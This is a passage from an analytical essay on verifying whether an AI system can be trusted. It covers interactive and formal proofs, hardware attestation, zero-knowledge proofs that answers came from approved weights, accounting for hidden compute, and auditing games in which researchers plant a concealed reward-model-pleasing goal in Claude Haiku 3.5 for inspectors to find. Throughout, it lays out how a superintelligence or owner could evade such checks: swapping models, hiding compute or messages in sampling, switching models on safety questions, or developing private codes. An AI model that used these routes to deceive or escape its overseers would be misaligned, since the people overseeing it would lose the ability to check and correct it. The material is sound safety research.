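With a second prover, the verifier can check a computation exponentially longer than any it could carry out itself. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), a survey of the mathematician's research, compares this to questioning two suspects and checking their stories against each other. The provers may share a goal and even agree on a strategy beforehand, provided that they can't communicate during the questioning. This is an advantage over schemes that fail if AIs collude, but somebody has to keep two superintelligences from communicating.

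These results apply to precise mathematical claims, but much of what people want from AI depends on human judgment. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give the example of a long legal contract that is acceptable only if an expert would approve every passage. They want a single untrusted AI to prove that the contract is acceptable while the expert reads only a small part of it. An earlier result shows that this is impossible for tasks where the answer depends on every one of the expert's judgments being right, because the verifier has to check them all.

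Chen and colleagues consider "robust" tasks, for which changing a small fraction of the expert's judgments doesn't change the overall answer. For such tasks, the verifier can check a few judgments at random. Their most efficient method needs a number of checks roughly proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the fraction that can change without affecting the answer. They argue that robustness is a natural requirement because human judgments contain errors anyway.

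Trustworthiness is unlikely to be robust in this sense. Suppose a contract has 10,000 passages and the expert reads 500 at random. If 100 passages are bad, the chance of missing all of them is less than 1 per cent. If only one is bad, the chance of missing it is 95 per cent. A superintelligence that behaved well except on the one occasion when it seized power would be like the contract with one bad passage.

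People also make mistakes when they check proofs, especially when they are tired. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical guarantees assume a verifier that carries out every check exactly. A 300-line program comes close to meeting that assumption.

### Models that prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a language model to supply such proofs. The model had 6.3 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and its task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers no larger than 10,000. A proof for this task can be simple. For example, the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, because 6 divides both and 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, so it can't be larger than 6.

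With ordinary training, the model gave the correct answer 99.8 per cent of the time but produced no proofs. When Amit and colleagues trained it on records of successful exchanges with the verifier, it proved its answer 60.3 per cent of the time. Rewarding it for convincing the verifier raised this to 78.3 per cent. Including intermediate steps of the calculation in the records worked best. The model then proved 96 per cent of its answers, although the share of correct answers fell slightly, to 98.6 per cent.

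When the model fails, the user goes without an answer but is no less safe, because the verifier rejects wrong answers whatever the model does. This guarantee is much stronger than high average accuracy and doesn't require inspecting the weights. But each proof covers only one answer and provides no evidence about how the model would behave if it controlled a power grid.

Two numbers also have only one greatest common divisor, so an untrusted system can't choose which correct answer to give. A request for a drug, a business plan or a computer program usually has many acceptable answers, and the system can choose among them. If a program's specification doesn't cover running time, the system could write a program that meets the specification but leaks a password through its timing. A proof wouldn't prevent this, because it rules out only answers that violate the specification.

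### Proofs for powerful AI

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof-carrying code from packet filters to the most powerful AI systems. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Under their proposal, powerful chips would run only programs that carried a proof of compliance, and dangerous machines, such as DNA synthesizers, would not operate without one.

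*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

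The guarantee may be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it will. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part. Their scale for the world model runs from no model, through a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, to models that scientists have audited or derived from physics. The most ambitious specification would encode everything people might want in every situation.

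A self-driving car is one example. Its specification is a rulebook, and its world model covers certain scenarios, including the weather and the likely behavior of other road users. The guarantee also includes a plan for when the world model is wrong. Monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold while the car drives. If they don't, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of essential rules.

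They also give a formula for how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model has at most probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that provably satisfies its specification for n steps in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this minimum probability is about 99 per cent after 100 steps, but only 37 per cent after 10,000. A superintelligence that acts continually would need an extremely accurate world model, or a conservative one.

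### Deploying the software instead of the AI

Tegmark and Omohundro consider the workings of language models too messy for people to prove much about them. They suggest using neural networks to discover algorithms, having AI rewrite these as ordinary software with proofs, and deploying only that software. The inspector then never has to decide whether the AI that wrote the software is trustworthy.

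Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, describes "vericoding", in which a person writes a specification and an AI produces both a program and a proof that the program meets it. He reports that AI succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. On the easier task of proving that an existing program meets its specification, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. His group was also working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal.

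A success rate of 27 per cent is tolerable here because the checker catches every failed proof, so a failure only wastes computing time. The numbers are also from 2025. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that by late 2026 AI could produce formal proofs on a scale that would have been hard to imagine when Tegmark and Omohundro wrote their paper.

It is less clear how much of a neural network's ability people can turn into such software. In an earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted its algorithm as a Python program, which his group then translated into Dafny and proved correct for all numbers. He called this a toy example. He conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to export a larger fraction of their knowledge, since people can put some of their knowledge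 into code and cats can't. But people still can't write down how they recognize a face.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes two objections in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so developers who used only verified software would be at a disadvantage. He also thinks it is too easy to turn a tool into an agent, because anyone could repeatedly ask the tool which action would be best and carry out the answer.

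His second objection applies mainly to software that is general enough to answer such a question. A verified program for steering a rocket can't plan a coup, even if someone runs it in a loop, but a verified program that can advise on anything might be able to. To rule that out, its specification would have to cover nearly everything a superintelligence could do. So this approach works best for narrow tasks, where it avoids the need to trust a superintelligence. Two superintelligences that have to deal with each other can't avoid that need in the same way, because neither can replace the other with a narrow program.

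### Proofs about the network itself

A network that stays in use needs proofs about its own weights. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible input, which becomes impractical as the inputs get longer. A small network that picks the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has about 17 million possible inputs, but with 20 numbers it has more than 10³⁶.

A compact proof replaces most of those runs with an understanding of how the network works. Proving, for example, that the network always gives larger numbers more weight than smaller ones covers an enormous number of lists at once. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues wrote such proofs for very small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, that had learned to find the largest number in a short list. They proved lower limits on the networks' accuracy and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more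 understanding of the mechanism. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) says that their approach gives stronger guarantees than its own because it uses access to a model's internals, rather than only querying the model, but that the approach did not yet scale to the problems and models the paper studied.

Even a successful proof of this type falls short of what an inspector of a superintelligence needs. A network proved right on at least 99 per cent of inputs could still betray people on the remaining 1 per cent. The inspector needs a guarantee about the worst case, and trustworthiness is much harder to define than "largest".

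Hatfield-Dodds considers verifying the weights of large models completely intractable. Even a model with a few billion parameters, which he calls very small, is far too large for existing tools to handle usefully. He adds that treating a computer's numbers as ordinary real numbers would make a proof's conclusions irrelevant. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1, because the computer rounds the intermediate result. A proof about a network must account for many billions of such roundings, since an attacker could exploit them.

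These objections apply to existing networks and existing tools. Developers might still be able to train networks that are easier to verify, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend when they call for making verification part of training. The proofs by Gross and colleagues don't show that training such networks is possible for anything like a modern language model.

### What the specification leaves out

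Even if proofs became easy to find, the inspector would still need a formal specification of trustworthiness, and nobody has one. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. Specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a definition of harm and a very detailed model of what happens to people who take the advice. The specification could instead say that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful. But to verify that, the inspector would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs from its weights, which the certificate was supposed to make unnecessary.

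A measurable stand-in for harm may also stop working once a system tries to satisfy it. For example, the number of complaints might be a reasonable measure of a chatbot's harm until the chatbot learns to talk people out of complaining. A more capable system will find more such gaps, so the more dangerous the system could be, the more accurate the specification has to be.

The world model has the same weakness. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Formal verification of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 ruled out certain bugs but did not prove that the rover would land safely. Dickson says that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. On those figures, perfect software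 would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion more complicated ones. Simulating a body would also require accurate data about its starting state. A map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes.

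A critical reply to Dickson objects that he attacks a stronger claim than most of the proposals make. Proving that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating the human body. This is a fair defense of Dalrymple and colleagues, who give that example, but a less convincing one of Tegmark and Omohundro, who also imagine AI that would design only molecules "provably safe for humans".

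Other defenders point out that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. That works well for what the engineers build themselves, but not for everything else a system might affect. For example, a program's author can prove that no input will make it crash, but proving that it will never crash someone else's computer would require knowing every undiscovered fault in every computer it might contact.

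Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They say a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that any safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out elaborate plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The first two points are right, but the third is weak. An AI may be able to predict whether its own plan will work without being able to predict every way another plan could do harm. Even if its model were good enough for that, people would have no independent reason to trust the model.

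Hatfield-Dodds thinks the approach only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. That is mostly true, but moving the problem can be useful, because many experts can examine an explicit model of how a disease spreads, while nobody can examine the assumptions contained in a trillion weights.

Dickson also expects that AI won't help much with modeling and specification until it is superintelligent, by which time it will be too late. A superintelligence under inspection could provide this help, but the inspector has no reason to trust it. The inspector can accept a proof even from an enemy, because the checker will reject it if it is wrong. But no program can check in the same way whether a specification captures what the inspector wants. A weaker inspector that let the superintelligence write the specification would therefore be relying on the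 system it was inspecting.

### Properties narrow enough to write down

Some useful properties are much easier to specify. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues add AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time, chips that people can slow down or switch off remotely, and sensors that erase their secret keys when somebody tampers with them.

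It can also be easier to specify what a whole system should do than what each part should do. Nobody can write a formal definition of a picture of a pedestrian, so nobody can prove that a car's vision network recognizes pedestrians correctly. But engineers can define a collision in terms of positions and speeds, and try to prove that the car avoids collisions even when its vision network makes certain mistakes.

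Each of these guarantees has limits that a superintelligence would look for. It could persuade an employee to hand over valid credentials, or design a pathogen that isn't on the synthesizer's list. A chip that works only in one country relies on signals to determine its location, and somebody could fake them. Dalrymple and colleagues mention verified systems that attackers have already broken into by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover.

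Such properties restrict what an untrustworthy system can do. They can reduce how much depends on the system being trustworthy, but they don't show that it is. If a superintelligence can't start a laboratory's equipment without two people's approval, wrongly judging it trustworthy is less likely to lead to a pandemic.

Two superintelligences could use narrow guarantees for property they control jointly, for example by proving that a fund pays out when certain conditions hold. They would probably also be much better than people at writing precise agreements. But each would gain from leaving a gap that only it had noticed, as with a jointly designed successor.

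## Checking that the code shown is the code that runs

Even a perfect reading of a model's weights, or a proof that the model is safe, does not help if the owner runs a different model instead, runs a second one alongside it, or replaces it the next day.

Companies also change models without meaning to deceive an inspector. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites a test on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent in three months. Customers could not go back to the earlier version. Companies also often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, and the compressed model keeps its name even though some of its answers may change. An inspector who approved the original file may therefore not have checked the version in use.

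### Hashes and signed reports

The check that takes the least computation is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Two parties can confirm that they hold the same trillion weights by comparing their 64-character hashes. At 2 gigabytes a second, a computer can hash a terabyte of weights in under ten minutes.

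A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but not which file a machine has loaded. If an inspector asks a remote machine for the hash of its weights, the machine can send the right hash and run something else. The weights can also change after the machine has correctly reported their hash. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes attackers who alter weights in memory or as they move from storage to the GPUs, the chips that do most of an AI system's arithmetic.

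Attestation moves the calculation into hardware that the owner supposedly can't tamper with. The manufacturer vouches for a secret key inside each processor. When the processor starts a protected program, it hashes the software it loads and signs the result with that key. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. The inspector also sends a fresh random number for the processor to include in the signed result, to stop the owner from reusing an old one.

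According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the signed report covers the software loaded at launch. If the weights load later, the approved program has to hash them itself and reject any with the wrong hash. The inspector then has to rely on that program having no bug that would let somebody change the weights afterwards.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that this hardware protection slows a Llama model with 8 billion weights by under 7 per cent and one with 70 billion by almost nothing. The UK AI Security Institute has used such hardware in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

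However, attestation depends on the hardware being secure. The strength of the evidence also depends partly on how far the inspector trusts the vendor (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026). An owner who extracts a processor's secret key can sign a false report about any program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, calls the record of such hardware "mixed at best". In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind.

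Manufacturers can't repair most flaws in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An inspector could take a random sample of chips apart, scan them layer by layer and compare the result with the published design. But matching a scanned layout to its design is an open problem, according to Baker and colleagues. The inspector would also have to show that the design itself contains no backdoor.

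Attestation is therefore good evidence that an ordinary cloud company hasn't swapped one model for another, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence hasn't, if it has the chips and may have designed them. Two superintelligences that built a machine together could at least watch the chips being made.

A signed report also doesn't show what will run later. The inspector can ask for new reports at random times, or insist on chips that start only with approved system software (secure boot). On many chips, the owner can switch secure boot off. Manufacturers have tried to remove that option, but attackers have found ways around that restriction.

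### Proofs that an answer came from the approved weights

Cryptography can provide part of this check without trusting the owner's chips. The owner first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them, and then attaches a proof to each answer. According to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), the proof shows a verifier only that some set of weights matches the commitment and, in the declared network, produces this answer from this question. The proof is "zero-knowledge", meaning it reveals nothing else about the weights.

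An inspector who has examined the weights can calculate the commitment independently and check that it matches. This connects the weights the inspector read to the later answers, and the owner can't break the connection by tampering with a chip. The inspector has to trust only the cryptography and the computer that checks the proof.

Proofs are still slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for a 7-billion-weight model and 2.4 seconds to check it. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, producing a proof for a trillion-weight model would take more than 15 hours. The paper's own protocol is much faster because the owner commits to a full record of the calculation but reveals only the values along a path through the network. Checking takes 12 milliseconds,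 but the proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and the inspector sees only part of the calculation.

Other designs also reduce the wait. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of the network separately, so that many machines can work at once. With *FlashProve-Next* (2026), the proving work depends only on the weights used to produce an answer, which helps with models that activate only a few parts at a time.

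Even a perfect proof that the approved weights produced an answer leaves the owner some freedom to choose the answer. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. If the owner can pick the random numbers, it can generate a thousand answers, keep the one it likes best and prove that the approved weights produced it. This choice can also hide about 10 bits of a secret message. The inspector can prevent this by fixing the random numbers in advance and requiring the proof to cover the choice of words.

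A proof also covers only the answer it is attached to. A superintelligence could attach valid proofs to everything it tells the inspector while another program on the same machine breaks into a bank. A power grid could reject every command that lacked a proof, and the owner would then gain nothing there by swapping the model. But a grid can't wait several minutes for a proof of each command, and the bank may accept commands without one.

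### Running a sample again

Instead of demanding proofs, the inspector can have the owner log the model's questions and answers, then rerun a random sample on machines the inspector trusts. If another model produced 1 per cent of the answers, rerunning 300 of them would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. Sampling is therefore good at catching an owner who routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but it is likely to miss a superintelligence that needs a substitute only once.

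Honestly repeating a computation doesn't always give the same answer, because the additions may happen in a different order, which affects the rounding. In some models, the parts that process a question also depend on what other users are asking at the time. Baker and colleagues identify six such obstacles and think developers can remove them all, for example by using whole-number arithmetic and repeating entire batches of questions. They estimate that storing the data adds about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of running the model. The main expense is repeating the work, so checking 1 per cent of the answers takes about 1 per cent as much computation as producing them all.

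This method doesn't require trust in the owner's chips, but somebody has to supply a trusted set of machines. Baker and colleagues suggest putting these machines in a room within a room. The inspector's side runs the machines in the inner room, and the owner's side controls what leaves the outer room so that the inspector can't steal the weights.

The log is the weak point because it contains only what the owner chose to record, and the recorded program may itself be deceptive. Baker and colleagues give the example of code that switches to a safer model whenever a question concerns safety. Rerunning that program would reproduce its answers exactly, so the inspector also has to read the code and test the weights it uses in other situations.

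### Where the weights came from

In March 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in xz, a data-compression program included in many versions of Linux. The release packages contained a build script that was missing from the public source code. During the build, this script extracted malicious code from files that looked like test data. Even a careful reader of the public source would not have seen the step that put the backdoor into the program.

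Reproducible builds are meant to reveal when a released program doesn't match its published source code. Programmers set up the build process so that the same source code and tools always produce exactly the same program. Anyone can then rebuild it from the public source and compare hashes with the released version, so one independent person is enough to catch a mismatch. This would not catch a backdoor in the public source itself, or one added by the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code.

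A signature from the developer is weaker evidence. In early 2026, attackers published a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to AI models, by compromising its automated build system. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that a compromised build system can produce valid signatures because it normally signs the releases. They also show how much code surrounds a model. Their example of a complete AI system uses 48 open-source projects, which depend on 11,508 packages and contain about 392 million lines in total.

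Cesarano and Monperrus argue that reproducible builds cannot work for trained weights. Training makes millions of small adjustments, and tiny differences in rounding or GPU timing accumulate. Two honest runs of the same procedure give different weights, so a mismatch between hashes is not evidence of tampering. A released model's hash identifies the file but does not show how it was made.

The claim that training is "inherently non-reproducible" is too strong. Baker and colleagues mention that Google DeepMind trained the first Gemini models on computing infrastructure it described as fully deterministic. Even then, an independent inspector would have to repeat the entire training run to reproduce the weights, whereas rebuilding a typical program takes minutes or hours.

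A reproducible build is useful because it links a finished program, which is hard to read, to source code that people can read. For a model, the corresponding source is the training program and its data, which may run to trillions of words. An inspector who reproduced the weights exactly would know where they came from, but could predict the model's behavior no better than its developer could.

Evidence about training can still rule out some lies, such as a claim that a model never learned from certain data. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training, and the inspector repeats the training between a few randomly chosen pairs of checkpoints. A cheating developer might join parts of different runs, or submit "training" code that copies in weights prepared earlier. Inspectors can make this harder by requiring random starting weights and a random data order,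 and by testing each checkpoint for memorization of the data just used to train it. Researchers have tested these defenses only to a limited extent, and a random data order isn't possible when a model generates its own training data as it learns.

Hardware and cryptography can also help, but neither yet covers a complete training run for a leading model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that training a large model entirely inside a protected processor is often impractical. Its design keeps the random numbers and the state of the model in the protected processor, gives the heavy calculations to ordinary GPUs, and repeats a random part of those calculations to check them. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) produces zero-knowledge proofs about training. For a challenge of 512 tokens, proving the operations it covers takes 15.7 seconds for the smallest model tested and 130.6 seconds for the largest,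 which has 13 billion weights. At the slower rate, one machine would need about 8,000 years to cover a trillion tokens, so an inspector could check only samples.

Samples are likely to miss a small amount of extra training, which may be enough to plant a backdoor. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their methods might verify a rule about 90 per cent of a model's training data but not a rule about all of it.

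### Showing that nothing else is running

None of these methods rules out a second program. For that, the inspector has to account for the other party's whole computing capacity.

One proposal is to use up the machine's spare capacity. Suppose a machine can do 100 units of work an hour and the approved program needs 60. The inspector gives it another 40 units of work that is hard to do but easy to check, with a deadline it can meet only by using all its spare capacity. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes timed tasks that could serve this purpose. One multiplies large matrices. Another squares a number repeatedly, and because each step needs the previous result, extra chips can't speed it up.

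But the other party may know a faster method. If it can do the approved program's work in 30 units instead of 60, it can meet every deadline and have 30 units left for something secret. It could also find a shortcut for the inspector's task. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that even matrix multiplication can be done with fewer multiplications than the schoolbook method uses, and nobody knows the smallest number possible. A superintelligence might well find a better method and not disclose it.

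Baker and colleagues suggest assuming that the declared work ran as efficiently as possible, and watching for unusual patterns of power use that might reveal a new method. This helps when the inspector knows roughly what the best method is. Two superintelligences inspecting each other would each have to estimate what methods the other might have discovered.

A test of the machine's memory is harder to cheat. Suppose a machine has 1,000 gigabytes of memory and the approved program needs 600. The inspector can fill the other 400 with random data, then ask for pieces of that data and of the approved weights at unpredictable times. Random data has no pattern, so even a superintelligence can't compress it much to make room for another program. Baker and colleagues describe a similar check, in which devices attached to the network load a large amount of data into a cluster of chips and ask for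 it back. The inspector has to know how much memory the machine has and set deadlines too short for it to fetch the data from somewhere else. The owner can't use the spare memory while it's filled, so this check suits a short negotiation better than years of cooperation.

Measuring electricity use is less disruptive but much less precise. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much computation an owner could deliberately hide from the meter. On Nvidia's A100 GPUs, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the declared capacity in the worst case. One deliberate schedule hid at least 41 per cent. With the strictest additional rules, such as letting the inspector repeat the declared work under observed conditions, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent, which would still be the capacity of 5,900 GPUs at a site with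 100,000.

These checks only cover machines that the inspector knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that a careful party could hide a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Running one copy of a model can take far fewer. A trillion weights, at one byte each, would fit in the memory of 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. Searching for hidden facilities may therefore limit how many copies a superintelligence can run in secret, or how quickly it can train a successor, but it can't show that no secret copy exists.

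### What is ready

Baker and colleagues divided the task of checking whether another country is following an AI agreement into four parts: confirming that its declared uses are reported accurately, that those uses obey the rules, that known computing centers do nothing else, and that there are no hidden centers. The whole scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, because a country that wants to cheat will choose whichever part is easiest to evade.

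In 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that only three methods, all of which rely on people, could provide some assurance with little preparation: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Building a leading model usually involves hundreds of people, any of whom might report a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. But Baker and colleagues were unsure how well these methods would work if a government used a small, loyal group and watched it closely.

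They thought that without substantial research progress, a determined country could probably get around both security features inside AI chips and external devices that monitor network traffic or power. Nobody had worked out how to tell from a cluster's traffic that it had run only the declared program, or how to catch every forged training record. Even existing devices might have to be installed by the million. The later results on power use support their caution about power monitoring.

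Their standard is also easier to meet than one for superintelligences. They wanted to detect uses of thousands of chips over several months, and accepted that smaller uses might go undetected. They expected that automation could leave fewer people to interview. Two superintelligences might have no employees, only copies of themselves, and a copy that shared its original's goals would have little reason to report it.

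## Experiments in which inspectors examine models with planted traits

An inspector who is certain which weights are running still has to work out what they will make the system do. Researchers measure how well inspectors can do this with auditing games, in which one group trains a hidden goal or behavior, called a planted trait, into a model and a second group tries to find it. The first group can score the result because it knows what it planted, whereas nobody knows for certain what an inspector should find in an ordinary model.

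### A model with a hidden goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a trait in a version of Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers during training, and the language model might learn to please the reward model at the user's expense. To produce this behavior on purpose, Marks and colleagues first trained their model on text that included documents about an invented Oxford University paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as a dislike of telling users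 to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that four teams examined a model without being told its hidden goal, which was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. An inspector could easily notice individual oddities, such as chocolate in an omelette recipe, but finding their common cause was harder. Three of the teams found the goal. That is encouraging, but four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the test.

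AI inspectors can repeat the game as often as researchers like, because each run starts without memory of the last. In 2025, Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an inspector that could talk to the model, search its training data and use tools for reading its internals. It found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of runs. Its main weakness was settling on an early guess and not looking for others. When many copies worked in parallel and another program combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Anthropic warns that this figure may be unrepresentative, because its researchers used the same game to develop the inspector.

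Anthropic found that both the reading tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. But the two were not really separate sources of evidence, because the main reading tool, a sparse autoencoder, had learned from the training data. At any point in a network, the activations form a list of thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything individually. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that learns to rebuild such lists by adding together a few patterns, called features, from a large stock. People or AI models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. One feature in the Marks model, for example, was active for chocolate in recipes. The training score measures how closely the autoencoder rebuilds the activations, not whether the labels are right or whether the stock includes the feature an inspector needs.

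Anthropic's AI inspectors could win with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but they failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the documents about the invented paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspect that autoencoders may work partly as a complicated way of searching the training data. They also found that inspectors who could search only the early training data, which contained those documents, often found them almost at once. Inspectors who could search all the data did worse because they looked mainly at data from the later stages of training.

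The training data thus came close to stating the planted trait outright. An ordinary model's data would rarely do so, and a superintelligence is unlikely to give its training data to a rival. The results most relevant to whether one system can judge another by inspecting it are therefore those in which the inspector had access only to the model.

### Models that put activations into words

Some newer tools use one language model to describe another's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. An inspector runs the suspect model on some text, records its activations and asks the oracle, for example, "What word is this model hiding?" The question contains placeholders where the recorded activations go. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the recorded one, the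 oracle continues with

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula rescales v to the same length as h before adding it, so that neither drowns out the other.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. In some, the suspect model had instructions to talk in a particular style, such as like a pirate, and the oracle has to describe the style. In others, the oracle has to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion weights took only 10 hours on one H100 GPU.

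Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on secrets that did not appear in the text. Each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading internals. On a test with secret instructions, it scored 59 per cent, compared with 52. The researchers also taught models facts about invented people, such as their favorite foods. Oracles for three openly available models gave the right answer about 14 per cent of the time from the activations produced by a person's name alone, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35 per cent of the time.

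This is real progress, but an oracle that is wrong about the secret word four times out of five is unreliable. Its answers also rarely express uncertainty, because it wasn't trained to do so. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that answers can also be vague, and that test scores can mislead because an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. The inspector then learns nothing that reading the text wouldn't have revealed. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is only weak evidence that the activation doesn't contain it.

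Oracles need training examples with known answers, which nobody has for a model's private reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this requirement with a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two models that start as copies of the inspected one. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The usual measure of success is

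1 − (error of the rebuilt activations) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

which is 0 for a useless description and 1 for a perfect one. Their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well and still contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The autoencoders made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and further training barely changed that rate. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurred over several neighboring words was more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the text. Nobody can similarly check claims about what the model was thinking, so the error rate for those claims is unknown.

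The two copies might also develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader would miss. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The activations rebuilt from these altered descriptions were only slightly less accurate, so there was little sign of a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still expect that enough training would eventually produce one.

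AI inspectors then used the tool in the Marks game. The tool had been trained only on general text, which included none of the documents about the invented paper. Even so, inspectors with no access to the model's training data could identify the hidden goal. In a typical successful run, the inspector got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions from the tool that linked this to known biases of reward models. Some descriptions named the Oxford study. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not reliably help.

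This is the strongest evidence from this game that a model's internals can reveal a hidden goal, but it has two weaknesses. The tool started as a copy of the inspected model, so its own weights already contained traces of the invented documents. The result also depended on which layer the tool read. A tool that read activations two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned individual preferences but never the reward model behind them. An inspector who didn't already know the answer might have chosen that layer and missed the goal.

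Better training can make the descriptions more accurate, but the obvious methods have drawbacks. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a judge reward true claims and penalize false ones. This worked well as a short final phase, but using it throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. They also found that every test score rose in the first 100 rounds of training, but some then fell even as the rebuilt activations kept improving. Repeating the original text in a description helps the second copy rebuild an activation, but it doesn't help an inspector who already has the text.

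### Reading compared with talking

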